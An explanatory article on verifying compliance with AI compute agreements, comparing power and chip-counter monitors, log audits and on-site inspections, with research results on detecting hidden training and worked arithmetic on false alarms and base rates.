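# Two-stage verification of AI activity: monitors, log audits and inspections

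## What two-stage verification is

Two-stage verification checks whether an organisation that runs AI computers follows a rule. Cheap instruments, such as power meters, monitor the computers continuously and raise an alarm when the activity looks wrong. People then examine the records of what the computers did, or visit the building, to find out whether there was a real violation. They also do some of these slower checks at random, when no alarm has sounded.

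The verifier uses instruments outside the computers to decide where most inspections go, because both kinds of check have weaknesses. The verifier has to infer from the instruments' readings what a computer is doing, and sometimes infers wrongly. Inspectors with access to hardware, records and staff can learn far more, but their visits take a great deal of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes. Inspections also bring outsiders into buildings full of commercial and state secrets.

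### The parties and the rules

The verifier is the state, international body, regulator or auditor that does the checking. The operator is the party being checked, which runs the data centre or develops the AI. Some papers call it the "prover". *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) treats the operator as a "covert adversary", which may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. Such an operator is unlikely to turn inspectors away, since a refusal would suggest guilt. It is more likely to tamper with an instrument, falsify a record or move the forbidden work to a place where nobody checks.

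The rule might ban undeclared training, which means the operator must report every training run. It might cap the operator's computing. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines a compute threshold as the quantity of computing above which a violation becomes possible, and an agreement can state it as a total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) or as a speed (FLOP per second). The rule might also allow the operator to serve only approved models to its users. Checking this requires evidence of which model produced an answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic method in which the provider commits to one model and then proves that each response came from it. Finally, the rule might require the operator to report truthfully how much computing it uses and for what.

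These rules raise much the same questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) from the research organisation RAND, divides them into four. Did the operator do the work it declared? Does that work comply with the rule? Did the declared machines do anything else? Are there undeclared machines? A cheat needs only one gap, so a scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest answer. For example, a perfect audit of declared work is of little use if half the chips are in a building the verifier doesn't know about.

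### Accelerators, training and inference

An accelerator is a chip built for AI computing, such as the familiar graphics processing unit (GPU). A data centre houses accelerators, often thousands of them, and provides the power, cooling and network links they need. An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights. Training creates or changes a model. The accelerators run data through the model, measure the error and adjust the weights, and they repeat this cycle thousands or millions of times. The largest training runs occupy hundreds or thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. A large model does not fit in one accelerator's memory, so each chip holds a share of the weights and the chips constantly exchange results. Inference runs a finished model to produce answers, without changing its weights.

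The *Summary* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, points out that most chips that do inference can also train. A hardware inventory therefore cannot verify an operator's claim to run only inference. Large-scale training does leave traces outside the chip, in the traffic between machines and the pattern of power draw, but these do not reveal the purpose of a training run. Shavit observes that beneficial and harmful models need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

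What verification has to establish depends on whether a rule forbids all training at a site or only some. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) distinguishes inference-only verification, which has to establish that the chips are used only to run permitted models, from training verification, which has to establish that training stays within agreed limits. Lui considers training verification arguably more technically demanding, though it would allow some training to continue.

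### Three levels of check

A first-line monitor is a cheap check that runs continuously and raises alarms. It may measure electric current at a single chip or sit further out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors (2026)*, for example, places its recording at the link between a data centre's machines and the outside world. An alarm means that something may break the rule, but it is not yet a finding. Two figures describe the quality of a monitor or any other check: the detection rate, which is the share of violations it flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of permitted activity it flags.

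Log audits and on-site inspections are the secondary checks, which cost more than monitors but are more reliable. A log audit examines records of what the chips did, to check that the records are true and complete and that the activity followed the rule. An operator could rewrite a record after an alarm, so the operator gives the verifier a commitment as soon as the record exists. A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, that hides the record's contents but exposes any later change to them. The verifier can later ask for the record, compare it with the fingerprint and replay part of it, rerunning the recorded computation to see whether it gives the recorded output.

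An on-site inspection is a visit by the verifier's staff to examine hardware and records and interview people. It usually requires managed access, which means agreed limits that protect secrets, such as covering equipment or restricting access to some rooms.

| | First-line monitor | Log audit | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Power, network traffic and other outward signs | Records of jobs, code, data and results | Chips, cabling, seals, records, staff |
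| Cost | Low per job, after the expense of fitting sensors | Moderate: storage, analysts, trusted computers for replay | High: trained staff, travel, escorts, disruption |
| Speed | Seconds or minutes | Slower, and always after the event | Slowest, unless inspectors live on site |
| Intrusiveness | Low, if the sensor records nothing else | High, unless the audit keeps code and data confidential | High, even under managed access |
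| Reliability | Limited: the verifier infers the work from outside | Good, if the records are complete | Good on hardware and tampering; weaker on past work |

Log audits and inspections have different weaknesses, so neither is always more reliable. An inspector can count the running accelerators in a hall and look for broken seals, but cannot see what they computed last month. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) says that inspections of data centres will probably detect forbidden training only if the chips keep activity logs. But those logs are worth little if the operator has tampered with the chip that writes them. The two secondary checks support each other, and a serious alarm may call for both.

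Low cost is also relative. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise measurement may require a sensor on every accelerator, which would mean millions of devices worldwide. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but would have larger margins of error.

A secondary check can be triggered by an alarm or other grounds for suspicion, such as an employee's tip, or it can be routine or random and need no suspicion at all. Triggered checks use inspectors efficiently, but they can miss what the monitors miss. An operator who learns to keep the power meter from raising an alarm could avoid inspection. The operator cannot avoid random checks this way, and these checks also give the verifier some idea of how much the monitors miss. Wasil and colleagues list periodic visits, permanently stationed inspectors, and "challenge" inspections, which are made at short notice on suspicion and have precedents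 in arms control.

### From Shavit's proposal to the reports of 2025

In Shavit's March 2023 paper, the part of the system that runs all the time keeps records and raises no alarms. At random moments, the chip's built-in software saves a copy of the model weights in its memory, together with a hash of that copy. The moments are random so that the operator can't swap in false weights just before each one. The operator also keeps a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors draw a random sample of chips, confirm each serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. The operator must then produce a transcript that accounts for the weights behind each hash.

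Two-stage verification includes physical inspections because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat the features meant to guarantee accurate logs. Most such attacks damage the chip, though, and Shavit expects an inspector to be able to see the damage.

Shavit also calculated how many chips inspectors would need to check. A training run of about 10²⁵ operations, spread over a year, would occupy some 314 H100 chips, a leading accelerator of the time. If the operator owns 100,000 chips, one drawn at random has about a 0.3 per cent chance of belonging to the run and holding a telltale hash. Inspectors would need to draw 771 chips a year for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. For a worldwide stock of ten million chips more powerful than the H100, they would need roughly 232,000 draws a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors,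 somewhat fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency has.

Those numbers are encouraging for very large runs, but they worsen quickly as runs get smaller. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would need only ten H100s for a year, and finding one of those ten among 100,000 takes about 24,300 draws, close to a quarter of the stock. A monitor that pointed inspectors to the right rack, even unreliably, could save most of that labour.

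In 2024, Wasil and colleagues described a wider range of verification methods. Their ten methods range from satellite images and customs data to inspections and chips that report their own misuse, and they expect the strengths of one method to make up for the weaknesses of another. The detailed checks rely on physical access, which lets inspectors compare chip identifiers with the declared inventory, read activity logs and look for altered hardware. They also name the obvious ways to evade verification, which are hiding machines and doctoring logs.

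*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that many of the ideal technical solutions do not exist yet, but that more access can often stand in for them. Chips that prove their own location would need better protection against tampering, whereas inspectors could count chips and set up cameras straight away. To show that the counted chips are not training a large model, the paper proposes "compute accounting". The operator keeps a register of what each chip did, the verifier confirms the register, partly by replaying the recorded work, and the two establish that too few chip-hours are left unaccounted for to allow a violation. This is much harder than counting chips, since replay requires a computing facility that both sides trust.

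Baker and colleagues grouped verification methods into six layers in July 2025. One is security features inside the chip. Two more use separate devices: taps on the network between chips, and analogue sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three, which rely on people, are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer, fully built, could in principle verify compliance on its own, so the layers are more redundant than sequential. They do advise a staged response to ambiguous signs, starting with a request for clarification and allowing more intrusive measures later.

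Inspections support the layers in this scheme but are not a layer themselves. The paper lists visits to suspected hidden sites, which are too easy to evade on their own, as a supplement. The scheme also relies on random inspections to reveal tampering with the chips and sensors. According to the paper, the layers that rely on people will likely be usable first. The technical layers will probably remain possible to circumvent until research advances substantially.

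Also in July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rated how verifiable broad types of agreement would be. They found that rules on what data centres compute would be unverifiable if states adopted them immediately, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. This is compatible with MIRI's summary of Scher and Thiergart, which says that in-person inspections could begin almost immediately. Inspectors can already establish where chips are and how many there are, but it would take the five years of work to establish what the chips compute without exposing the operator's secrets. Even then, the design by Harack and colleagues would require physical access. It depends on commitments and a jointly secured neutral data centre, and it assumes that both sides inspect all the hardware and then monitor it continuously. They leave open whether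 human judgment should be part of every check or only the rare cases where automated signals are ambiguous.

### What exists in December 2026

No AI treaty with inspections appears to be in force, so no one has run the full sequence of monitoring, log audit and inspection under one. These three parts are at very different stages of development.

Physical inspection is the most mature method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates it as deployable now, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes video inspections of data centres as relatively established. The latter also suggests that export controls could serve as a trial for the methods a broader agreement would need. Both ratings concern viewing the hardware. The most demanding kind of audit would involve short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring against active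 deception. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an assessment by Brundage and colleagues that such an audit is not yet feasible.

Monitors are still experimental. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the supply of one GPU and detected hidden training within seconds. The result is promising but far from a test on a hall of 100,000 chips with an operator who adapts to the detector. Experts disagree about purpose-built hardware, with estimates in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility between rival states.

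A treaty signed today would therefore have to rely on blunt measures. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), the blogger David (in Somerville), who disclaims expertise, expects that a pause on training would for now mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. He thinks better tools would allow the machines to be turned back on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that no state is known to have adopted, requires hardware to be turned off where verification cannot give sufficient assurance, and requires inspectors or other approved means to confirm that it stays off.

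### The example site

A numerical example makes the trade-offs between alarms, audits and visits easier to follow. An invented data centre has 100,000 accelerators, and its operator has declared the site to the verifier. It runs 10,000 jobs a day, and the rule allows only inference. One job in 10,000 is forbidden training, so the verifier has to find an average of one forbidden job a day.

All these figures are assumptions, chosen for easy arithmetic. The proportion of forbidden jobs is the least certain, because an honest operator would have none, and one determined to cheat might hide a single long run or split it into hundreds of small pieces. If the site's accelerators were H100s running at full theoretical speed, the whole site could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in just over a day. An average job uses at most ten accelerator-days, less than a ten-thousandth of the computation in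 such a run.

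## First-line monitors and how often they err

At the example site, the verifier has to pick out about one training job a day from 10,000 jobs, without reading the operator's code or its customers' questions. This is possible in principle because training and inference load an accelerator differently. Both run text forward through the model, but training then runs a backward pass, which works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*), so training on a given amount of text uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the weight update stands out most. Its speed probably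 depends more on memory than on arithmetic, and it appears as a brief dip in the chip's current.

### The rhythm of training

A large training run also makes a site's power demand rise and fall in a regular cycle, because thousands of accelerators compute at the same time and then pause together to exchange results. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on protecting the grid from these swings, a large cluster's load may drop by 80 to 95 per cent in a fraction of a second, and may do so every few seconds. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, put the typical pace at about one cycle a second, with computing taking up 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle.

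The rhythm can be strong enough to be detected outside the building. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes a yearlong recording by the American utility Dominion that contained a cycle of about 0.40 hertz, or one every two and a half seconds. The cycle came from the data centres' workload, though analysts first took it for a stability problem in the grid.

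During inference, a server's power draw normally fluctuates irregularly over a wide range of frequencies, because the server answers many users at once, adding new requests and removing finished ones at every step.

### Four tests

Four studies from 2026 tested how well a verifier could use these differences. Rahman and Tajdari used readings from the chip, and Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe to its power cable. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a power meter for a whole facility. Kimpson, working alone, also used the power cable, but with a different kind of detector. In the table, accuracy means the share of all recordings that the detector sorted correctly, and a window is a short stretch of a recording.

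| Study | Sensor | What the verifier has to trust | Data | Main result | Hardest concealment tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, June | Counters inside the chip | The chip's counters, the data link and the monitoring software | Measured: 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy, 98.9% detection, 3.06% false alarms | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, September | Fast current probe on one GPU's power cable | Its own probe | Measured: 1,610 five-second recordings | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with an added rule |
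| Kimpson and colleagues, October | Power meter for the whole facility | Its own meter | Simulated | At least 96% detection at 1% false alarms | At least 87% detected over a day, at 0.1% false alarms per run |
| Kimpson, November | Current probe on one GPU's power cable | Its own probe, and a baseline recorded on the operator's chip | Measured: 23.4 hours | All 188 hidden episodes found; one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | At least 99.9% of windows flagged |

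The rows are not directly comparable because the research teams used different hardware and different kinds of permitted work, and each chose its own forms of concealment.

### Sensors at the chip

Nvidia's chips already report their power draw, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and data traffic. Rahman and Tajdari read nine such counters once a second, which does not measurably slow the chip. They recorded 867 runs of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining, on hardware ranging from a laptop GPU to the B200 data-centre chip. They fitted a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees, and tested it on runs they had held back. Five seconds of readings worked nearly as well as thirty. When they fitted the classifier to eight of the GPU models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy stayed above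 99 per cent, so a verifier might not need a new classifier for every new chip.

At a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent, the classifier wrongly flags about one in 33 permitted windows as training, which is a heavy burden at a site where nearly all activity is permitted. Because the classifier gives a probability, the verifier can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for an alarm, but the classifier will then miss more training.

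The classifier did worst on disguises that were new to it. In 421 of the training runs, the researchers had tried to make training look like something else. When the classifier's data included examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. The range of 43 to 87 per cent is for disguises left out of the data, which the researchers had devised with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. It caught disguised training spread over several GPUs much more often, at least 99.6 per cent of the time. That is encouraging because large-scale training always needs many chips, but the test machines had at most eight.

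All these figures assume that the counter readings are reported honestly. The operator's own software normally reads the counters, so whoever controls that software could report false readings. Rahman and Tajdari therefore list three protections: a way of reading the counters that the operator cannot alter, a signed channel for the readings, and proof that the monitoring software is the agreed version. They leave open whether anyone can build the necessary hardware. The problem is smaller when the suspect is a cloud customer rather than the data centre's owner. A customer does not control the host machine, so the verifier needs to trust only the cloud provider.

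Gargiulo and Kulp measured electric current instead of using the counters. They clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200, a data-centre GPU, and took about ten million samples a second. An auditor can own such a probe, and its readings never pass through the operator's software. The 930 ordinary recordings covered 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and the 97 per cent accuracy applies to models that the researchers had kept out of the fitting. A much slower and cheaper sensor might be enough, because almost all the signal lay below 20,000 cycles a second and accuracy was still about 95 per cent after they cut the sampling rate 256-fold.

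The researchers used another 680 recordings to test four disguises, fitting the detector to three and testing it on the fourth each time. It caught three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. For the hardest disguise, they added a rule that searches for the dip of the weight update, which raised detection to at least 98 per cent. However, they had set the rule's threshold to avoid any extra false alarms on their ordinary recordings, so the lack of extra false alarms there is a poor guide to how the rule would perform on other permitted work. Concealment also reduced the operator's training speed by between 28 and 69 per cent.

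A later cross-check by Kimpson suggests that false alarms could be a serious problem for this kind of detector. Kimpson refitted two versions to the published recordings and applied them to new ones. The version fitted to disguised training flagged every window in which the GPU was reading users' prompts, which is ordinary inference. The version fitted without the disguises flagged only 2.4 per cent of those windows but missed one disguised run completely. Differences in equipment may explain part of this, since the refitted detectors reached only 91 per cent accuracy on the original recordings. Even so, a detector that is hard to deceive may be useless for some kinds of permitted work, and the verifier would have to test it on the site's actual work to find out.

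Owning the sensor also requires physical access, because someone has to fit a probe to every monitored GPU and protect it from tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp think the regulator would probably have to monitor the site continuously.

### Checking against a baseline

Kimpson's method tests whether the chip is doing what the operator has declared, rather than trying to recognise training. The verifier first records the current while the GPU does each kind of permitted work, which in this experiment meant generating answers, reading prompts and idling. An algorithm then scores every later five-second window by how much it differs from those recordings, and an alarm starts when the scores for three out of five consecutive windows exceed a threshold. The verifier doesn't need examples of forbidden work and doesn't have to guess how an operator might disguise it.

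On the test day, Kimpson's recordings of declared inference contained 188 complete episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. An alarm was on during every episode. In 47 cases it was already on when the episode began, and in the others it started after a median of three seconds.

The low number of false alarms is weaker evidence. The GPU ran inference for only half an hour of the 8.8 hours of declared work and was idle for the rest. That half-hour produced no alarms, but a test that short can't rule out a rate as high as 6.3 false alarms an hour. The test also covered only one small model.

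The monitor's accuracy depends on the baseline recording, and mistakes in that recording can be obvious or go unnoticed. If the verifier leaves out a permitted activity entirely, the monitor raises alarms whenever that activity occurs, so the verifier knows something is wrong. A monitor whose baseline included only answer generation was useless, because it was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time that the chip was idle.

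The monitor can fail unnoticed if the operator trains a model while the verifier is recording the baseline. The verifier sets the threshold so that only a small share of the baseline windows, 5 per cent in this case, lie above it. If training makes up about that share, the threshold rises to the level of the training, and similar training later stays below it. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to 340 windows of permitted work, detection of one kind of hidden training fell from 100 per cent to zero. Permitted inference still caused no alarms, so the verifier would have seen no alarms from either activity, just as at an honest site.

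An honest mistake can have the same effect. In another test, Kimpson used recordings of the idle chip to set the threshold but left them out of the data that defined normal work. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes, again with no false alarms.

The verifier can guard against this by running known training on the chip and checking that the alarm goes off. This check would have exposed the monitor with the misplaced idle recordings, which flagged only 0.17 per cent of the known training. It would not have exposed the monitor with the 18 corrupt windows, which flagged over 99 per cent of openly run training but missed hidden training. The test work therefore has to resemble the violation the verifier is worried about. Kimpson also advises verifiers to witness the baseline recording and to spread it over several sessions. In one exploratory test, a monitor with a baseline from a single session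 flagged 29 per cent of ordinary inference on other days.

### One meter for the whole site

A meter on the main supply would spare the verifier from fitting a probe to each of the example site's 100,000 accelerators, but it would measure only the total for the building. Kimpson and colleagues tested this option in simulation because they had no recordings from a real facility. In their model, one large job, either training or inference, accounts for 90 per cent of the AI load. Smaller training jobs run in the background in both cases.

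The detector works on five-minute recordings. It cuts each recording into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz, compared with the typical level in that frame. A real training run speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links clog, so the rhythm drifts. To follow it, the researchers borrowed a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. The detector considers every possible path through the frames, with one frequency for each frame, and gives each path a score:

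score = (sum of the signal strengths along the path − number of frequency steps between frames) ÷ number of frames

The monitor scores possible paths through the frames of a recording and keeps the highest score. A steady or slowly drifting rhythm scores well because it is strong in frame after frame and a path can follow it with few steps. The peaks of irregular demand jump about, so a path that follows them loses too many points to score well. The researchers set the alarm threshold at the score that 1 per cent of the simulated inference recordings exceeded.

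With that threshold, the detector caught 96 to 100 per cent of undisguised training, depending on how far the rhythm drifted. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98 per cent with no drift but only 23 per cent with moderate drift. A modest meter is enough, provided it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent.

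Training went undetected in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute recordings when it was concealed. But a large training run lasts for days or months, so the verifier can accumulate evidence. The researchers converted each recording's score into a number that is usually below one for inference, multiplied these numbers together over the day, and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000. For example, a score that only one inference recording in 100 would reach counts as 5, so five such recordings in a row trigger the alarm. This rule is much stricter than a 1 per cent threshold on each recording, which would cause about three false alarms a day at a single meter.

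The rule caught 44 per cent of the best-hidden runs within an hour, 75 per cent within six hours and 87 per cent within a day. Waiting longer would not have helped much, because evidence did not accumulate over time in 25 of the 200 simulated runs. With this form of concealment, the operator needed 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result, although that figure comes only from a very small model.

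It is uncertain how well this would carry over to a real data centre. The simulated training is based on published measurements, but the researchers designed the simulated inference themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. The 0.40 hertz cycle that Dominion recorded is within the range the detector searches, but below the 0.5 to 1.5 hertz of the simulation's main training runs.

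Some sites may also have no rhythm to detect, for lawful reasons. Large power swings cause problems for the grid, so operators have begun to smooth them. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that smoothing software completely removed the training pulses from the power draw of a very large cluster. Utilities are also starting to set limits. Cheerla and Yogarathnam cite a rule by Southern Company, an American utility, that caps a site's power swings at 10 megawatts for frequencies between 0.1 and 5 hertz, which covers the detector's whole range. If a battery does the smoothing, the verifier can move the meter to between the battery and the accelerators. That may not help if software does the smoothing. A flat reading at such a site is not evidence that the operator runs only inference.

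### Permitted work with a regular cycle

The power meter can also raise false alarms, because the detector responds to any persistent cycle at roughly the expected pace. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that do not train a model, including a non-AI program that repeats the same calculation, an inference service whose requests arrive at regular intervals, and a cycle caused by the hardware's power management. They tested three classifiers that used more information than the single score, each set to a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent on simulated inference. All three classified each load as training in 97 to 100 per cent of recordings.

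Such cycles may be common. The researchers measured a power-management cycle of 0.31 to 0.45 hertz in a single A100 GPU whenever its load varied, though they expect this cycle to weaken relative to the training cycle when many chips run together. They also think that bulk inference, such as running a model on a large set of test questions, may produce a training-like cycle. The 1 per cent false-alarm rate therefore holds only for sites whose permitted work resembles the irregular inference in the simulation.

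If two jobs draw power in the same pattern, any detector that uses only power will flag both equally often, however good the meter is. The verifier could list the frequencies known to come from innocent sources at each site and ignore them, as gravitational-wave researchers do with interference from their own instruments. But this would leave a blind spot at every frequency on the list.

### Training split across cloud providers

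Each of these sensors monitors a single chip or site. A developer could also split a training run among several cloud accounts or providers, so that each part is too small for the rule to cover. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes detecting this from records that cloud providers mostly keep already, such as the hardware each customer rents and the traffic between machines. Providers would also have to verify their customers' identities and share information about large jobs with each other or with a regulator.

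Their method first compares each job with three thresholds: total operations, operations per second and the speed of the links between machines. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and a job that exceeds one or two counts as potential training. If the law applies to runs above 10²⁶ operations, they suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ for this first step, to catch the pieces of a larger run. The method then adds up each customer's suspicious jobs, combining those that follow one another and those that run side by side and exchange a lot of data. If the combined total or speed is too high, it marks the customer "to-be-inspected".

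The main argument for the method is that a developer can add misleading activity to a training job but cannot remove the computation and communication that the training needs. Seferis and Fist support this with reasoning and algorithms but ran no experiments. They acknowledge that the method would fail in one case, when the parts of a training job exchange almost no data. Other researchers had already cut communication about 500-fold, but only for models of up to a billion parameters. Seferis and Fist expect that even a thousandfold cut would leave detectable traffic in the largest runs.

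Seferis and Fist prefer false alarms to misses, and their method would probably produce many false alarms. A popular inference service, for example, could eventually pass the threshold for total operations without training anything. They consider the extra inspections manageable because few companies can afford to train frontier models, and they expect fewer than ten providers to be able to host that training. The scheme relies on those providers to keep honest records and know their customers' true identities. Rahman and Tajdari add that the scheme would fail if customers could disguise training as other work, and they offer their classifier as a way for providers to prevent this.

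### Choosing a monitor

A verifier should start from the rule. The four sensor studies concern what kind of work a chip is doing, which suits a ban on all training at a site. A cap on total computing requires a measurement of quantity, and power is a poor guide to that. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, explain that the energy used by one operation varies with the data, the number format and the chip's settings, none of which the verifier can read from a meter. The same reading may therefore reflect a small amount of costly computation or a large amount of cheap computation. Spare capacity on the chip sets one limit on hidden work, and energy sets another:

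hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × uncertainty in their energy cost + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy cost of a hidden operation

In measurements on A100 GPUs, the worst case for hidden work was 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity, so the meter alone ruled out very little. The figure can exceed one because the chip runs some number formats faster than the declared format. The bound fell to 0.059 when the researchers assumed that the verifier could re-run the declared work and impose several other restrictions. At the example site, this would still allow hidden work equal to the output of 5,900 accelerators. If these were H100s running at full theoretical speed, they could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in under three weeks.

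How well a power meter works also depends on what work is permitted. If the operator may do some fine-tuning or small training runs, the meter will detect the rhythm of those runs too, and the verifier cannot reliably tell from it how large they are. A baseline works best at a site with a few well-defined kinds of work. An operator that serves many models under changing demand would have to declare far more, and Kimpson did not test how well the baseline would work there.

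The choice of monitor also depends on access. Chip counters are cheap and informative if the verifier can trust whoever controls the machine, as a regulator might trust a cloud provider that checks its customers. Between rival states, the verifier would want to own the sensors, and would have to choose between placing many deep inside the building and placing fewer farther out, where the signal is less specific. Tapping the network between chips is another option, with its own access requirements.

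The monitors also differ in what their alarms mean. Kimpson ran two detectors on non-AI work that was absent from the declaration. The baseline monitor signalled an alarm 99.8 per cent of the time, while a classifier fitted to recognise training raised none. Both were correct, since the work was undeclared but not training. An alarm from the facility meter means that the site's power has a persistent cycle, and a flag from the cloud scheme means that one customer's suspicious jobs add up to a lot of computing. None of these alarms establishes that the operator trained a forbidden model. Kimpson's baseline monitor even flagged every window of a run that discarded all its weight updates and so trained nothing. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which inspectors must investigate but which may have an innocent explanation, such as a mistake in the declaration or a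 necessary change of plan.

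## False alarms, thresholds and the number of checks

If violations are rare, nearly every alarm from even a good monitor is false. Suppose the verifier at the example site uses the classifier by Rahman and Tajdari, which detected 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work. Of the day's 10,000 jobs, 9,999 are permitted, and the classifier flags about 306 of them. It almost certainly flags the one forbidden job too. The verifier now has about 307 alarms, and any one of them has roughly a 0.3 per cent chance of being right. The general formula is:

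share of alarms that are right = (violations × detection rate) ÷ (violations × detection rate + permitted jobs × false-alarm rate)

The base rate, the share of jobs that are violations, matters more here than the quality of the classifier. If half the jobs were violations, the same classifier would be right 97 per cent of the time.

The real burden could be heavier, because Rahman and Tajdari measured their error rates on 30-second windows and an hour-long job contains 120 of those. If the errors were independent, about 98 per cent of permitted hour-long jobs would cause at least one false alarm. The verifier therefore needs a rule for combining the results from many windows into one verdict. The figures here assume that this verdict is wrong as often as the result from a single window.

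### Adding an audit and an inspection

Now suppose the verifier audits the logs of every flagged job and sends inspectors whenever the audit also finds a problem. Nobody has measured error rates for either check on AI data centres, so assume that the audit detects 95 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of permitted jobs. Assume that the inspection detects 90 per cent of the violations that reach it and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the permitted jobs.

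| Check | Jobs checked per day | Violations flagged per day | Permitted jobs flagged per day | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 10,000 | 0.99 | 306 | 0.3% |
| Log audit | 307 | 0.94 | 3.1 | 23% |
| Inspection | 4 | 0.85 | 0.003 | 99.6% |

Before any check, the odds that a given job is forbidden are 1 to 9,999. Each flag multiplies the odds by the ratio of the check's detection rate to its false-alarm rate. This ratio is about 32 for the monitor, 95 for the audit and 900 for the inspection. After all three checks flag a job, the odds that it is forbidden are about 276 to 1. The inspection has the lowest detection rate of the three but changes the odds most, because it so rarely flags a permitted job.

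These odds still depend on the assumed base rate. If only one job in a million were forbidden, three flags would leave a 27 per cent chance that the operator was innocent. An honest operator running 10,000 jobs a day would face about three inspections a day and a wrongful finding roughly every eleven months.

The chain provides this confidence but catches only about 85 per cent of violations, because a forbidden job escapes if any one of the checks clears it. With one forbidden job a day, about 56 a year would escape. The verifier could instead inspect after every alarm and record a violation if either the audit or the inspection found one. That would catch 98 per cent of violations but require 307 inspections a day and produce more than three wrongful findings daily.

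The calculation also assumes that the checks make their mistakes independently. A second check adds most when it uses different evidence from the first, because it is then less likely to repeat the same mistakes. Suppose 15 of the 306 false alarms come from one unusual but permitted kind of job, whose records also look like those of training, and the audit wrongly flags all 15. Only about 5 per cent of the audit's flags would then be right, instead of 23 per cent. If the inspectors relied on the same records and wrongly confirmed half of those 15 jobs, only about 10 per cent of their findings would be right.

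A cheat can also lower the detection rate by disguising training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught only 43 to 87 per cent of training under the hardest unfamiliar disguises. At those rates, the chain would catch 37 to 74 per cent of violations, even if the disguise did not mislead the auditors or inspectors.

### Moving the threshold

Raising the monitor's threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to choose a low threshold and accept more false alarms, and a cloud provider to choose a higher one to avoid flagging its customers.

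A regulator with few auditors might side with the cloud provider. If a higher threshold cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent and the detection rate to 80 per cent (both figures are invented), the example site would have about 11 alarms a day instead of 307, and the full chain would catch 68 per cent of violations instead of 85. Whether that is a good trade depends on how likely detection must be to deter the operator.

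Sometimes the threshold makes little difference. Kimpson, whose monitor compares a chip's current with a baseline recording, varied the share of baseline windows above the threshold from 1 to 10 per cent. At every setting, the monitor detected all 188 hidden training episodes and raised no false alarms during inference. The margin was thin, though, because permitted work scored between 0.39 and 0.68 on the monitor's scale, while training and other undeclared work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The overlap occurred only in the first few seconds of each inference run, but a small drift in the chip's normal behaviour could widen it.

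### False alarms at a large site

A false-alarm rate that looks low on one chip can be unmanageable across a large site. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, the example site's 100,000 accelerators would produce about 270,000 alarms a day.

However, one alarm from a mostly idle chip is too little data to estimate the rate precisely. If alarms occur independently, the site's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7,000 to 1.5 million alarms a day. Even 7,000 would be hard to handle, because at ten minutes per alarm they would keep about 150 auditors busy full-time.

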